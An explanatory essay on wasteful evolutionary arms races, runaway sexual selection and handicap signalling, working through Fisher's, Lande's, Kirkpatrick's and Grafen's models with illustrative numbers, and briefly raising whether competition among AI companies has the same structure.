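# Runaway sexual selection and wasteful evolutionary arms races, and how well they model races in AI

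## Why selection can leave every competitor worse off

Natural selection spreads inherited traits whose bearers leave more surviving offspring than others in the population. Many of the things organisms need to survive and reproduce are limited, such as mates in a season or light on a patch of ground. An organism that outdoes its neighbours takes a larger share, but the neighbours' descendants catch up, and eventually all of them use more resources to compete for the same total. The standard examples are the peacock's train and the tall trunks of forest trees. Such a contest is a wasteful race, in which each rival gains by escalating but all would be better off if all escalated less. Biologists have argued since at least the 1930s about how common these races are and whether the apparent waste has some use. Competition among companies developing AI may have the same structure, and the biological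 cases help in judging whether it does, because biologists can sometimes measure a contest's harms and benefits.

### Fitness, relative and absolute

An organism's absolute fitness is the number of surviving offspring it leaves. Its relative fitness is that number compared with its rivals'. Selection acts only on relative fitness.

A fraction *p* of a population carries some trait. The number of surviving offspring is *a* for each carrier and *b* for each non-carrier, and for simplicity every offspring inherits its parent's type. The population average is then *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, and the carriers' share of the next generation is *pa* divided by that average. If a mild winter doubles both *a* and *b*, the factor of two cancels and the carriers' share stays the same. The trait spreads whenever *a* is larger than *b*, even if its spread lowers both numbers.

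Wellbeing, meaning how well an animal's life goes for the animal, is also separate from fitness. A male that fathers twenty surviving young and dies of his wounds at four has twice the fitness of a male that fathers ten and lives in peace to fifteen. Fitness doesn't follow merit either. In *The Causes of Evolution* (1932), the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane gave the example of Christian saints and winners of the Victoria Cross, Britain's highest award for bravery in battle. Many of them died young because of the qualities people admired, and most of the saints had no children. The claim that a contest leaves everyone "worse off" can mean that everyone leaves fewer offspring or that everyone has a harder life. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other, and biologists have mostly collected evidence about offspring.

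### A contest in numbers

Antlers are a positional trait, meaning that their value to a stag depends on how they compare with his rivals' antlers. A pair that wins every fight in one generation may lose every fight in a later one. Thick fur, by contrast, keeps a fox warm however thick the fur of other foxes is. Many traits are partly positional. Speed helps a gazelle escape a cheetah, but if the cheetah will catch one gazelle in any case, a gazelle only needs to outrun one other gazelle.

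The simplest model of such a contest has two rivals, each of which can escalate or not. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose two organisms compete for resources that will support eight surviving offspring between them. If they are evenly matched, each gets enough for four. If only one escalates, by growing larger weapons or a taller stem, it gets enough for six and leaves enough for two. Escalating also reduces an organism's own surviving offspring by one.

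| | Rival restrains | Rival escalates |
|---|---|---|
| **Organism restrains** | 4 (rival gets 4) | 2 (rival gets 5) |
| **Organism escalates** | 5 (rival gets 2) | 3 (rival gets 3) |

A competitor has 5 offspring if it escalates against a restrained rival and 4 if it shows restraint too. If the rival escalates, it has 3 by escalating and 2 by showing restraint. Escalating therefore yields one more offspring whatever the rival does, yet when both escalate they have 3 each instead of the 4 each they would have had if both had shown restraint. Game theorists call a game with this ordering of payoffs a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each do better by informing on the other, but who both get longer sentences than if they had both kept quiet.

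Organisms can fall into this trap without reasoning. In a large population where individuals meet at random and one in a hundred initially escalates, the payoffs in the table imply that escalators pass half of the population in the twentieth generation and 99 per cent in the thirty-third. Meanwhile, the average number of surviving offspring falls from almost 4 to almost 3. These losses do not slow the spread of escalation, because an escalator always leaves exactly one more offspring than a restrained neighbour.

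The end state is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), which is a strategy that, once common, no rare alternative can outcompete. Formally, S is an ESS if, for every alternative T, either E(S, S) > E(T, S), or the two are equal and E(S, T) > E(T, T), where E(A, B) is the payoff to an organism that plays A against one that plays B. Escalation is an ESS because an organism facing an escalator gets 3 if it escalates and 2 if it shows restraint. Restraint is not an ESS, since an escalator among restrained rivals gets 5 to their 4. An ESS is only guaranteed to be stable, and it can be the worst outcome in the table for the population as a whole, as escalation is here.

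Most real traits vary by degree, so escalation stops at some point. Suppose the two rivals divide the same prize of eight offspring in proportion to what each invests in the contest, and each unit invested means one fewer offspring. The stable investment is 2 each, where the gain from investing slightly more equals the loss. Each rival receives 4, the same as if both had invested almost nothing, but keeps only 2, so the contest uses up half the prize. With *n* rivals, the fraction lost is (*n* − 1)/*n*, so ten rivals lose nine tenths of the prize.

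Limits on population growth complicate the evidence for this harm. A population whose members each leave three or four surviving offspring grows fast, and no environment supports that for long. Once crowding stops this growth, the average organism only replaces itself, whichever strategy prevails. The harm from the race may then appear as a smaller population. It may also have no effect on population size, if the offspring that escalation prevented would have starved anyway.

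### Three kinds of commons

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin imagined herders sharing a pasture. Each herder keeps all the gain from adding an animal, but all the herders share the loss of grazing, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin called this the tragedy of the commons. Around the turn of the century, biologists began using the phrase widely for cases in which individual competition for a shared resource lowers the yield or fitness of the whole group. In *The tragedy of the commons in evolutionary biology*, Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007) found that biologists were using the phrase for different things, and sorted the cases by what the competitors destroy.

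Competition sometimes depletes a resource that existed before the competition began, as in Hardin's pasture. Bacteriophages, viruses that multiply inside bacteria, can become so virulent that they wipe out the bacteria they depend on.

In other cases, the group loses something that its members make together. Cells of the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* gather into a fruiting structure that releases spores, but some of the cells that form it never become spores themselves. Strains that don't help build the structure produce more spores than those that do, so they can spread through a population until no cells build it and the population dies out.

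In the remaining cases, the competitors lose a benefit that exists only while they hold back. Some bacteria make bacteriocins, poisons that kill both the cell that releases them and other members of its species. The trait can still spread because the releasing cell's clone-mates are immune and take over the space the victims leave. The group would grow better if no cell made the poison.

Wasteful races are losses of restraint in this sense. When plants compete in height, the total amount of light stays the same, but they use material to grow taller that could have gone into seed. Rankin and colleagues compare this with a theatre audience in which the front rows stand up, and soon everyone is standing and nobody sees any better. They add that competition alone is not a tragedy. The waste comes from the resources the winner uses to compete, so if one plant shades out another and then produces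 as much seed as the two would have produced side by side, the group is no worse off.

They also separate two degrees of damage. In a collapsing tragedy, the resource disappears and the population may disappear too. Colonies of the Cape honey bee, for example, collapse when workers lay their own eggs instead of working. In a component tragedy, average fitness falls but the group persists. In *Melipona* bees, more larvae become queens than is good for the colony, though not all of them do. They recommend measuring the fall in fitness against a group whose members share the same interests and behave in the way that is best for the group. That baseline is reasonable, but nobody can usually observe such a group, and much of the disagreement over particular species is about what it would look like.

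Collapsing tragedies are also hard to study because they tend to wipe out the populations in which they occur. Rankin and colleagues expect living species to have defences against at least the most common kinds of cheating, because populations without them have already died out. If they are right, a survey of living species will underestimate how common ruinous competition has been.

### The argument before it had a name

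Charles Darwin put competition between members of a species at the centre of his theory, arguing in the *Struggle for Existence* chapter of *On the Origin of Species* that the struggle for life is most severe between individuals and varieties of the same species. He also knew that both sides could lose. In *Descent of Man*, he collected reports of wapiti, moose and reindeer with their horns locked together, and of the skeletons of two gnus in the same position.

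Haldane generalized from such observations, arguing that selection does not always make an organism fitter in its struggle with the environment. He called the opposite assumption a fallacy latent in most Darwinian reasoning. He thought the assumption was true for a rare and scattered species, but in a dense one the members compete with each other, and the results may be good for the individual but "ultimately disastrous for the species". His most dramatic evidence was the fossil record, in which enormous horns and spines often appear shortly before a group dies out. This evidence is weak because most lines of descent end in extinction, as Haldane says later in the book, so almost any striking feature will turn up before one. He admitted that his animal cases were uncertain, and said that proving the point for peacocks would require figures on the survival and offspring of long-tailed and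 short-tailed birds in the wild.

So Haldane turned to pollen, for which some of the figures existed. Plants shed far more pollen than their flowers need, because a grain that arrives a few hours early usually wins, and a plant that sheds less fathers fewer seeds. Grains from the same plant also compete. The botanist Heribert-Nilsson had studied evening primroses that made two kinds of pollen in equal numbers, one with a gene for red veins and one without it. Half the offspring should have had red veins and half white, but he got 254 red and 93 white because the pollen tubes without the gene grew more slowly. Haldane argued that a gene that speeds up the pollen tube can therefore spread even if it moderately harms the grown plant. He had once expected such genes to be overwhelmingly important, but he withdrew that claim after calculating that the strength of selection rises only very slowly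 with the number of competing grains.

Haldane compared the energy that goes into these contests with armaments, subsidies and tariffs, which absorb national wealth that might have better uses. But he disagreed with the Russian naturalist Peter Kropotkin, who saw competition within a species as always an evil and mutual aid as a great force in evolution. Some of the finest examples of mutual aid seemed to Haldane to result from the same kind of wasteful competition. Wind would pollinate most plants adequately, and would require less material than petals, scent and nectar do. But in an insect-pollinated species, a plant without showy flowers loses out, because insects carry its neighbours' pollen to the other flowers before the wind brings its own.

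A decade later the biologist Julian Huxley went further and judged competition within a species to be, on the whole, a biological evil. One of his examples was the *Kallima* butterfly, which resembles a dead leaf in minute detail. A rougher likeness would serve the species about as well, but each butterfly does better if birds overlook it and eat its neighbour. Huxley used this conclusion to argue against militarists and laissez-faire economists, who had cited nature as evidence that more ruthless competition brings better results.

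Ronald Fisher, the statistician who with Haldane helped to found the mathematical theory of selection, was more guarded. He wrote that natural selection can explain the instinct of males to fight over females only so far as it benefits the individual, which leaves open whether such instincts are in the aggregate "a benefit or an injury to the species". Many later authors dated this passage to 1930, but the blog post *False dating of Fisher on the 'benefit of species'* (2011) traces it to the 1958 edition of Fisher's book, after Haldane and Huxley had made their case. Fisher also explained why selection among species would rarely correct such an injury. Few closely related species compete with each other, while each species contains very many individuals and lasts vastly longer than any of them. He allowed one possible exception, sexual reproduction itself.

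### Where the views divide

The payoff table assumes that escalation produces nothing except a better position. In a real contest, escalation may have other benefits, such as providing reliable information about a mate or removing harmful genes. Haldane argued that competition isn't needed to weed out weaklings because the environment would do so anyway, but this could be false in a given species.

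Even a trait that burdens individuals without benefiting them may not harm the group. It does so only if the population would otherwise have been larger, better able to recover from a bad year, or less likely to die out, and this has to be shown case by case.

Competition can also help or harm those who take no part in it. Bees live on the nectar that plants produce in competition with each other, so what is waste for the plants can feed another species. But Haldane also mentions the orchid *Cryptostylis*, whose flowers induce male insects to try to mate with them, which spreads the orchid's pollen and does the insects no good. A cost that falls on those outside a contest is an external cost, and the two-player table does not include it.

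In the model with graded spending, escalation stops when spending another unit would lose a competitor more than it gains. By then, the competitors have together spent at least half the value of the prize. Kinship between rivals, or punishment of those who escalate, can stop it much sooner. If nothing stops it, escalation may continue until the population goes extinct.

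## Ornaments that spread because they are preferred

In the payoff table of the previous section, escalating brings the same gain however far the contest has gone. When females choose their mates, the gain can grow as the contest goes on, because a long tail benefits a male more when females prefer long tails more strongly, and that preference also evolves. Preference and ornament can then drive each other to extremes, which biologists call runaway, even if a female can learn nothing about the male from the ornament and it makes him less likely to survive. Her only benefit from choosing him is that other females will choose her sons.

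### Fisher's argument

Darwin explained the plumage of peacocks and pheasants by female choice, but he couldn't explain why females preferred such males. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently, accepted that fighting had shaped the males' weapons but rejected female choice. Fisher offered an explanation for the females' preference in a 1915 article for *The Eugenics Review*. *Conflicts in human progress* (Hartley, 1994) discusses that article. Fisher developed his explanation in *Sexual Reproduction and Sexual Selection* (1930), a chapter of his book on natural selection.

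Fisher treated a hen's preference for certain mates as a trait that evolves like any other. Suppose cocks with slightly longer tail feathers survive slightly better. A hen that prefers them has sons that inherit the longer feathers, so her sons do better than average and her preference spreads. Once many hens share it, long-tailed cocks also get more matings. The survival advantage may be tiny, but the mating advantage grows with the strength of the preference. Tails therefore keep lengthening past the best length for survival, as long as the extra matings outweigh the extra deaths. The hens with the strongest preference still have the most successful sons, so the preference strengthens too.

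The argument depends on genetic covariance, the tendency of genes for the ornament and genes for the preference to be inherited together. An example from UC Santa Cruz's teaching page *Runaway Sexual Selection* shows where this covariance comes from. Choosy females mate only with ornamented males, and the other females mate at random. If half the females are choosy and half the males are ornamented, the ornamented males get three quarters of the matings. Each ornamented male then averages 3/2 matings, and each plain male averages 1/2. The average across all males is still one, so the ornament only moves matings from one male to another.

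Now suppose that one gene produces the ornament and a separate gene produces the preference, and that carrying one gene at first made an animal no more likely to carry the other. Each offspring inherits each gene at random from one of its parents. Because every choosy mother had an ornamented mate, 55 per cent of the offspring with the ornament gene also have the preference gene, compared with 42 per cent of those without it. The preference gene is no more common than before, but from now on it will spread whenever ornamented males father more than their share of the young.

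*On the logic of Fisherian sexual selection* (Veller, Muralidhar and Haig, 2020) separates the association between ornament and preference genes into two parts in animals with two sets of chromosomes. A male may have inherited the ornament gene from his father and the preference gene from his mother, as a direct result of her choice. He may also have inherited both from the same parent, because earlier choices had brought them together. When the two genes are unlinked, as when they lie on different chromosomes, both parts contribute equally to the spread of the preference.

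Fisher expected ornament and preference to advance at a speed proportional to the development already reached, so both would grow exponentially. In courtship, females evolve to be easier to impress. Fine feathers can also frighten rival males away from a territory, but a male that retreats from an empty show is worse off for it, so males evolve to be harder to impress. Fisher concluded that ornaments used for threat might become striking but could hardly become extravagant.

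Fisher's argument also required that preferred males leave more young, which is easy to see in species where one male mates with many females. Many monogamous birds also have ornaments, and for them Fisher had to look for smaller advantages, such as pairing earlier in the season. If even 1 per cent of adults die each week, the males that pair first are more likely to live long enough to breed.

Fisher published no mathematical proof, but he set out a simple model in letters to the physicist Charles Galton Darwin. It contained inconsistencies. *Fisher's lost model of runaway sexual selection* (2020) corrects them and finds that the corrected model does produce runaway selection. Depending on the values chosen, ornament and preference grow until selection has used up the genetic variation, grow exponentially, or grow faster than exponentially. According to Grether and Hopkins (2024), in *Sexual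 Selection and Speciation*, biologists now widely accept Fisher's basic explanations, though they took another 50 years to model and test them formally.

### Lande's model

The best-known model is from Lande (1981). He considered species in which males contribute only genes and females have many males to choose from. Many genes affect the ornament and many others affect the preference, so both vary continuously, as human height does. Every female mates, and her preference does not affect how many young she has, so selection never acts on the preference directly.

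A male with a tail of length *x* survives in proportion to exp[−(*x* − θ)²/2ω²], where θ is the best length for survival and ω is the width of stabilising selection, meaning selection that favours an intermediate value. The larger ω is, the less a male suffers for having the wrong length. A female whose favourite length is *f* mates with him in proportion to exp[−(*x* − *f*)²/2ν²], where ν is her tolerance. Let *z* be the average tail length and *y* the average favourite. If both widths are large compared with the differences among males, the net force of selection on the tail is approximately

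β = (*y* − *z*)/ν² − (*z* − θ)/ω².

The first term is the pull towards the length that females prefer, and the second is the pull back towards the length that is best for survival. The changes in one generation are

Δ*z* = ½*G*β and Δ*y* = ½*B*β,

where *G* is the genetic variance of the tail and *B* is the genetic covariance between tail and preference. The halves are there because each trait appears in only one sex. The second equation expresses Fisher's idea. The preference changes although nothing selects for it, because its genes travel with the genes for the tail.

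Evolution stops when β is zero, and rearranging gives

*y* = (1 + ν²/ω²)*z* − (ν²/ω²)θ.

The model has infinitely many equilibria, which form a line, because for any average tail length there is some average preference that exactly balances the losses in survival. Males have the best tail length for survival at only one of these equilibria.

The slope 1 + ν²/ω² applies only to absolute preferences, one of Lande's three kinds, in which each female has a favourite tail length in centimetres. With relative preferences, a female favours males that exceed the current average by some amount, and the slope is ν²/ω². The ornament's mating value is then entirely positional, since lengthening every tail by a centimetre changes no male's attractiveness. With open-ended preferences, females always favour the longest tail, and the slope is 1/ω². *Evolution of Mating Preference and Sexual Dimorphism* (Lande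 and Arnold, 1985) gives the general form.

Whether a population moves towards the line or away from it depends on the direction in which it travels. By the two response equations, the preference changes by *B*/*G* for each unit of change in the tail. If *B*/*G* is smaller than the slope of the line, the tail catches up with the preference and the population comes to rest. If *B*/*G* is larger, the preference moves ahead faster than the tail can follow. The gap between *y* and the line is multiplied each generation by

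1 + [*B* − (1 + ν²/ω²)*G*]/2ν²,

which is greater than 1 exactly when *B*/*G* > 1 + ν²/ω². That is the condition for runaway.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the best tail length for survival is 10 cm, and that ν² = 40, ω² = 80 and *G* = 4, all in square centimetres. The slope of the line is then 1.5. Male tails start at 10 cm and females on average prefer 12 cm, so β is 2/40, or 0.05, and the tail grows by 0.1 cm in the first generation. In the stable case *B* is 2, so *B*/*G* is 0.5 and the gap shrinks by 5 per cent a generation. In the runaway case *B* is 10, so *B*/*G* is 2.5 and the gap grows by 5 per cent a generation.

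| Generation | Stable: average tail (cm) | Stable: average favourite (cm) | Runaway: average tail (cm) | Runaway: average favourite (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 12.00 | 10.00 | 12.00 |
| 1 | 10.10 | 12.05 | 10.10 | 12.25 |
| 10 | 10.80 | 12.40 | 11.26 | 15.14 |
| 20 | 11.28 | 12.64 | 13.31 | 20.27 |
| 50 | 11.85 | 12.92 | 30.93 | 64.34 |

The two cases look much alike for the first ten generations. In the stable case, the tail then settles at 12 cm and the preference at 13 cm, and a male with an average tail is about 2.5 per cent less likely to survive than one with a 10 cm tail. In the runaway case, a male with an average tail in generation 50 is only about 6 per cent as likely to survive as one with a 10 cm tail. Selection is by then much too strong for the approximation to be accurate, so the last row shows only the direction of change.

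The stable case also produces waste. If females had started out preferring 14 cm tails instead of 12 cm, the tail would have evolved to 14 cm under the same genetics and stayed there. Mead and Arnold (2004), in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, suggest that evolution towards a stable point like this may be the most common form of sexual selection in nature, because it needs less extreme genetic values than a runaway does. Preference alone can therefore exaggerate an ornament, which is "runaway" in the loose sense, without the ever-increasing speed that defines runaway in Fisher's sense.

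Females usually carry the genes for the ornament too, and can be harmed by it. Lande and Arnold added a female version of the trait with its own best value for survival. Selection on females slowed the runaway, but it did not move the line of equilibria or, under their main assumptions, change the condition for runaway. When the line is stable, the female trait at first changes along with the male trait, then slowly returns to its own best value. This fits the plain hens of many species with ornamented males.

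### Two genes instead of many

Mark Kirkpatrick's 1982 model reduces the process to two genes. *A Guide to Sexual Selection Theory* (Kuijper, Pen and Weissing, 2012) works through it alongside Lande's. One gene determines whether males have an ornament, and the other determines whether females prefer ornamented males or mate at random. The ornament lowers a male's chance of survival, but females lose nothing by being choosy, as in Lande's model.

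Suppose an ornament lowers survival by a fifth, and choosy females are three times as likely to accept an ornamented male as a plain one. While the ornament is rare, its mating advantage offsets the lower survival if 12.5 per cent of females are choosy. If fewer are, the ornament disappears. As the ornament becomes common, the choosy females' matings are divided among more ornamented males, so the percentage needed rises, reaching 30 per cent when almost every male is ornamented. Above 30 per cent, the ornament spreads to all males. Between 12.5 and 30 per cent, ornamented and plain males coexist along a line of equilibria like Lande's.

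Nothing in this model can accelerate without limit. A male either has the ornament or lacks it, and once all males have it, females have nothing left to choose between. Mead and Arnold therefore say that two-gene models can't produce a runaway trait. In simulations by Veller and colleagues, when the choosy version of the preference gene started at a frequency of 25 per cent, the ornament spread to every male and the preference stopped rising. When they let the ornament gene mutate, plain males kept reappearing and the preference went on spreading for thousands of generations. When they started the choosy version at 15 per cent instead, the ornament was lost.

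Because of this threshold, something else has to make the preference common first. Fisher suggested that the early ornament gave a small survival advantage. Another possibility is a sensory bias, a general responsiveness that evolved for some other use. Female guppies tend to prefer males with larger and brighter orange spots, and Rodd and colleagues (2002) presented evidence that this preference began as a by-product of an attraction to the colour orange itself. Fisher's process could start from either, because it needs an initial preference but places few limits on its origin.

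### Do the genes go together?

If *B* is positive, breeding from males with larger or smaller ornaments should change the females' taste as well. Wilkinson and Reillo (1994), in *Female choice response to artificial selection on an exaggerated male trait*, tested this with stalk-eyed flies, whose eyes sit at the ends of long stalks. For 13 generations they selected some lines for males with a wide eye span relative to body size and others for males with a narrow one. Females from the wide lines preferred males with a wide span, as did females from an unselected population. But females from the narrow lines preferred males with a narrow span, so selection on the males had reversed the females' taste.

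This is the clearest evidence for the covariance between preference and ornament, though it doesn't show that the covariance created the ornament. In *Male eye span in stalk-eyed flies indicates genetic quality*, Wilkinson, Presgraves and Crymes (1998) found that a wide eye span also signals a genetic benefit to the female's offspring. Females choosing mates for that benefit would produce the same covariance.

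Male sticklebacks turn red in the breeding season. *Positive genetic correlation between female preference and preferred male ornament in sticklebacks* (Bakker, 1993) compared related males and females and found that redder males tended to have female relatives with a stronger preference for red. Breeding families and comparing relatives measures the covariance between ornament and preference as it exists in the population, without many generations of laboratory selection.

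The evidence from guppies is less clear. Houde and Hankes (1997), in *Evolutionary mismatch of mating preferences and male colour patterns in guppies*, compared natural populations and found that the colours females preferred didn't match the colours males had. This is a weaker test of *B* than a breeding experiment, because predators may limit male colour in some streams and not others, whatever females prefer. But it is evidence that a population's ornaments don't simply reflect its females' preferences. Biologists have since bred guppies for more and less orange and for stronger and weaker preference, to search for genetic variants that affect both.

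A positive covariance is easier to find than one large enough for a runaway. *B*/*G* equals the genetic correlation between preference and ornament multiplied by the ratio of the preference's genetic standard deviation to the ornament's. In the worked example, where the line has a slope of 1.5, a correlation of 0.2 would produce a runaway only if the preference's standard deviation were at least 7.5 times the tail's. An approximation by Kirkpatrick and Nick Barton puts the upper limit of the correlation at 0.5, which would still require a ratio of at least three.

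Roff and Fairbairn (2014), in *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating*, simulated populations of 10,000 animals to see what correlation mate choice would create. With absolute preferences and no natural selection on the ornament, the correlation was at most 0.2 if a female could inspect five males and at most 0.4 if she could inspect twenty, but it could reach 1 if she could inspect a hundred. Real females inspect few males, with a median of about three across the 20 species for which Roff and Fairbairn found counts. Peahens also averaged three, though that figure comes from only 11 birds.

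Lande's condition correctly predicted most of the simulated runaways, but it failed when preferences were relative and natural selection also acted on the ornament. Roff and Fairbairn nonetheless concluded that rapid joint evolution of preference and ornament is unlikely in nature, and that the best place to look for it is lekking species, whose males gather in one place to display. The condition seems right, but few populations are likely to meet it, at least with absolute preferences.

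### The cost of choosing

Comparing males takes a female time and energy and may expose her to predators. The models of Lande and Kirkpatrick leave out these drawbacks, and Kirkpatrick himself noticed that the omission matters a great deal. If choosing reduces a female's fitness at all, the line of equilibria collapses to a single point, where females mate at random and males have no exaggerated ornament.

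This is because, along the line, the extra matings an ornament brings exactly make up for the reduced survival it causes. A choosy female's sons therefore do no better overall than anyone else's, and she gains nothing to offset even the smallest disadvantage from choosing.

Day (2000), in *Sexual Selection and the Evolution of Costly Female Preferences*, puts this into equations. Let *p* be the average strength of preference, with zero meaning random mating, and let a female's fitness fall by *bp*². Selection on the preference is then β*ₚ* = −*bp*, selection on the ornament is β*_z* = ½[*ap* − 2*c*(*z* − θ)], where *a* and *c* set the strength of sexual and natural selection, and the rates of change are

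d*z*/d*t* = *G_z*β*_z* + *B*β*ₚ* and d*p*/d*t* = *B*β*_z* + *Gₚ*β*ₚ*.

Unless the two traits are perfectly correlated, both rates can be zero only if both forces of selection are zero. β*ₚ* is zero only when *p* is zero, and then β*_z* is zero only when *z* = θ. The size of the cost *b* affects only how long the population takes to reach this end point. A population close to a stable line moves along it towards random mating, and halving a small cost roughly doubles the time this takes.

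This is a serious objection, because a model of costly ornaments should not depend on the cost of choosing being exactly zero. Observation also can't establish that it is zero. Wilkinson and Reillo found no sign in their wild flies that choosing reduced females' survival or egg production, but such a study could easily miss a cost of a fraction of a per cent.

Andrew Pomiankowski, Yoh Iwasa and Sean Nee replied in 1991 by adding mutation. An elaborate ornament depends on many genes working properly, so a random mutation is more likely to reduce it than to enlarge it. Suppose that mutation shortens the average tail by *u* each generation. Males are then always slightly below the length at which matings and survival balance, so a longer tail always brings a net gain. Choosy females have sons with longer tails, and the sons' gain can pay for the cost of choosing. Subtracting *u* from the first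 of Day's equations and setting both rates to zero gives

*p* = *uB* / [*b*(*G_zGₚ* − *B*²)].

The preference now survives, and it is stronger when mutation does more damage and weaker when choosing costs more. It still vanishes if *B* is zero, so the result still depends on Fisher's covariance. But a cost of choosing is no longer enough to eliminate the preference. The outcome depends on the ratio between two small quantities, the damage done by mutation and the cost of choosing, and that ratio can't be worked out for a given species from a general argument.

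Day offers another solution, based on differences between places. If the best tail for survival changes across a species' range, animals that move keep bringing in genes suited to somewhere else. Males are never perfectly adapted to where they live, and selection on their tails keeps pulling the local preference away from zero. But when random mating is the least burdensome option for females, the preference still averages zero over the whole range, with females preferring longer tails in some places and shorter ones in others. That could explain why neighbouring populations differ, but not why peahens everywhere favour a large train.

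Costs also make a true runaway rarer, but not impossible. Hall, Kirkpatrick and West (2000), in *Runaway Sexual Selection When Female Preferences Are Directly Selected*, found that it can still happen if the females with the strongest preferences end up with sufficiently extreme males. Open-ended preferences were especially prone to it, while absolute preferences led to it only when females differed very greatly, as expected from the arithmetic above.

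### Runaway as the default explanation

The ornithologist Richard Prum argued in 2010 that biologists should treat the process described by Lande and Kirkpatrick as the null model of mate choice, the explanation that stands until evidence rules it out. It assumes only that ornaments and preferences vary genetically and that females act on their preferences. The genetic covariance between ornament and preference follows from the mating itself. In Prum's view, anyone who says that an ornament informs females about a male's quality needs evidence for that further claim. A female preference for long tails does not count as evidence, because the null model predicts it too.

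Prum's null model is the whole line of equilibria, stable or unstable, so the rarity of true runaways doesn't count against it. Its weakness is that it assumes choosing has no cost. That assumption is simple, but it is a special case, and with any realistic cost the model predicts no lasting ornament unless something like biased mutation is added. An alternative explanation also needs an extra assumption, so simplicity doesn't clearly favour either side. Prum's demand for evidence is still reasonable, because showing that an ornament is costly doesn't show that it is useful.

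The two explanations are also compatible. Mead and Arnold found that a runaway is possible in every family of models they reviewed, including those in which ornaments indicate good genes. An ornament could begin as a reliable sign of a male's condition and then evolve far beyond the size needed to signal it.

### What ends a runaway

Nothing in Lande's equations stops the runaway when *B*/*G* exceeds the slope of the line. The pull back towards the best tail length for survival grows as the tail grows, but the preference always grows faster. This would be true even if nearly all the males died, because the survivors would still father every offspring and selection depends only on how they do relative to each other.

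Fisher expected two checks on real runaways. When the tail gets long enough, the deaths it causes cancel its mating advantage, and both the tail and the preference stop increasing. Males are then left with an ornament that lowers their survival but brings them no more matings in total than they had before. The other check acts earlier, if so many ornamented males die before the breeding season that almost any survivor can find mates. Being preferred then gives a male less advantage, which weakens selection for the preference.

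A runaway may also run out of genetic variation, which is one of the outcomes in Fisher's corrected model. Selection can't lengthen tails further once all males carry the same genes for them. Variation needn't run out, because mutation supplies more, and in some of Roff and Fairbairn's simulations mate choice increased the heritable share of the differences in the ornament. Some of the models that Mead and Arnold reviewed never settle. When selection pulls both ornament and preference towards intermediate values, the two can cycle endlessly between growth and decline.

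Fisher thought the resting state would last far longer than the runaway that led to it. If so, ornaments evolved in sudden spurts, and the runaway is already over in most living species. A biologist who measures peacocks today is probably looking at a population near equilibrium, which it could have reached through a runaway that was eventually checked or through gradual evolution to a stable line of equilibria.

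## Ornaments that carry information

In Fisher's process, all a peahen can learn from a peacock's train is that other peahens are likely to admire it in her sons. In *Mate Selection* (1975), the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed instead that a large ornament is an honest signal, a display from which the receiver can reliably learn something about the sender's quality. He thought it was reliable because it was a burden. If he was right, females could not get the information they need from ornaments without the deaths and lost energy that ornaments cause.

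### The ornament as a test

Zahavi started from an objection to runaway selection. A female usually judges males by several traits, such as voice, colour and movement. If one of these has stopped reflecting a male's quality, a female that ignores it and judges by the others should get a better mate. The objection isn't decisive, because her sons will also be less attractive to females that still prefer the trait. But it led Zahavi to ask what the exaggerated trait itself might reveal.

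A peacock's train makes him easier for predators to see and perhaps easier to catch. A weak male with a long train will probably die young, so a male that survives with one has passed a test, and a longer train makes the test harder. Zahavi called this the handicap principle and suggested that it could explain why northern drakes are so colourful. Their breeding season is short, so females have little time to watch males and need a mark of quality they can read quickly.

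Zahavi thought ornaments had disadvantages for both sexes. Males lose time, energy and safety, while females may get less help from their mates and have sons that are less likely to survive. He accepted that a peahen would do better with an equally good male that had no train. The train makes sense only if she can't easily recognise good males without it.

The biologist John Maynard Smith replied that a choosy female's sons inherit the burden along with the quality, and that the burden might matter more. Richard Dawkins objected that, by Zahavi's logic, selection should favour males with only one leg and one eye. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019), a critical history of the theory, reports that three early mathematical models failed to support it.

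In Zahavi's original mechanism, weak and strong males grow the same ornament, and more of the weak ones die. In his 1977 version, each male adjusts his display to his condition, because a large display harms a weak male more than a strong one. Weak males then grow small ornaments and survive, and females can judge a male's condition from the size of his ornament. Most later theory builds on the 1977 version.

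### Strong males and weak males

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that males are either strong or weak, and that a female can see only whether a male's tail is long or short. Among males that survive to breed, those with long tails get twice as many matings as those with short tails. A male's fitness is his chance of survival multiplied by his matings, counting a short-tailed male's matings as 1.

| | Survival, short tail | Survival, long tail | Fitness, short tail | Fitness, long tail |
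|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong male** | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| **Weak male** | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A strong male gains 0.4 by growing a long tail, while a weak male loses 0.1, so only strong males grow long tails. A female that prefers long tails therefore gets a strong mate, even though she can't see strength directly.

This result requires that a given increase in display bring a high-quality male a larger net gain in fitness than a low-quality one. Biologists often say that the display must harm low-quality males more. Fromhage and Henshaw (2022), in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, follow the biologist Thomas Getty in pointing out that this is too narrow when fitness is survival multiplied by matings. Suppose a long tail raises a male's matings from one to two, but cuts a high-quality male's survival from 0.9 to 0.6 and a low-quality male's from 0.3 to 0.1. The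 high-quality male loses more survival, but his fitness rises from 0.9 to 1.2, while the low-quality male's falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

The condition makes honesty possible, but the display must also be large enough. If weak males in the table had a 0.3 chance of surviving with a long tail, their fitness would be 0.6 with a long tail and 0.5 without one. They would grow long tails too, and females could no longer tell the two types apart. Strong males would still have more to gain from longer tails, so they could stand out again by growing tails too long for weak males to match without losing fitness. An informative ornament can therefore escalate, like an uninformative one.

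### Grafen's model

Alan Grafen extended this argument to males of every quality in *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (1990). Females can't see a male's true quality *q*, so they infer a quality *p* from his level of display *a*. A male strategy is a rule *A*(*q*) that sets the display for each quality, and a female strategy is a rule *P*(*a*) that turns each display into an estimate. A male's fitness *w*(*a*, *p*, *q*) falls as he displays more and rises as females' estimate of him rises. Females lose fitness whenever their estimate is wrong.

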